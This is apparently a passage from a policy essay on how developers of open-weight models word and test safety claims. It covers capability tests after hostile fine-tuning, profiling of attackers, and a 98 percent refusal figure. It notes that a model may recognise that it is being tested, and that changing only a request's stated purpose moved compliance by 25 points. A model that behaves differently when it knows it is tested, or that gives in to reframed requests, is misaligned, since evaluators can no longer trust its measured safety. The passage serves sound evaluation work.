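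Next, the developer has to list the ways the model could contribute to the harm and choose a test for each. Failing a test is evidence of inability only if every model able to contribute in that way would pass it. For example, a model that can't write a new browser exploit may still write very good phishing emails. The list also has to be reasonably complete, because an attacker needs only one route that the developer left out.

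Besides showing that the model still fails these tests after hostile training, the developer should consider the attacker's own knowledge and resources. For example, the fine-tuned gpt-oss is weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures, which would hold back a novice much more than someone with laboratory experience. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, prior knowledge, money and time. A developer could use these attributes to state which attackers its claim covers.

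Because such tests are limited, even a careful one doesn't quite justify saying "could not". The gpt-oss experiment supports a narrower claim: "In our strongest attempt, with the methods and budget described here, the model stayed below our threshold."

**"The weights we published on 1 December, run with our standard system prompt, refused 98 percent of the 1,000 requests in the named test. We have not tested altered copies."** The fine-tuning experiments do not contradict this claim, because they changed the weights and the claim covers only the originals. It can still be wrong if the responses were judged poorly or the model recognised the test. The developer should also publish how the requests were worded. In Hadley's pilot, changing only the stated purpose changed the compliance rate by 25 percentage points, so a test made up of openly malicious requests will overstate how often the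 model refuses dangerous ones.

The 98 percent figure is somewhat useful to a bank that runs the published weights unchanged and with the same prompt, but it is of very little use to a government deciding whether the weights should be public.
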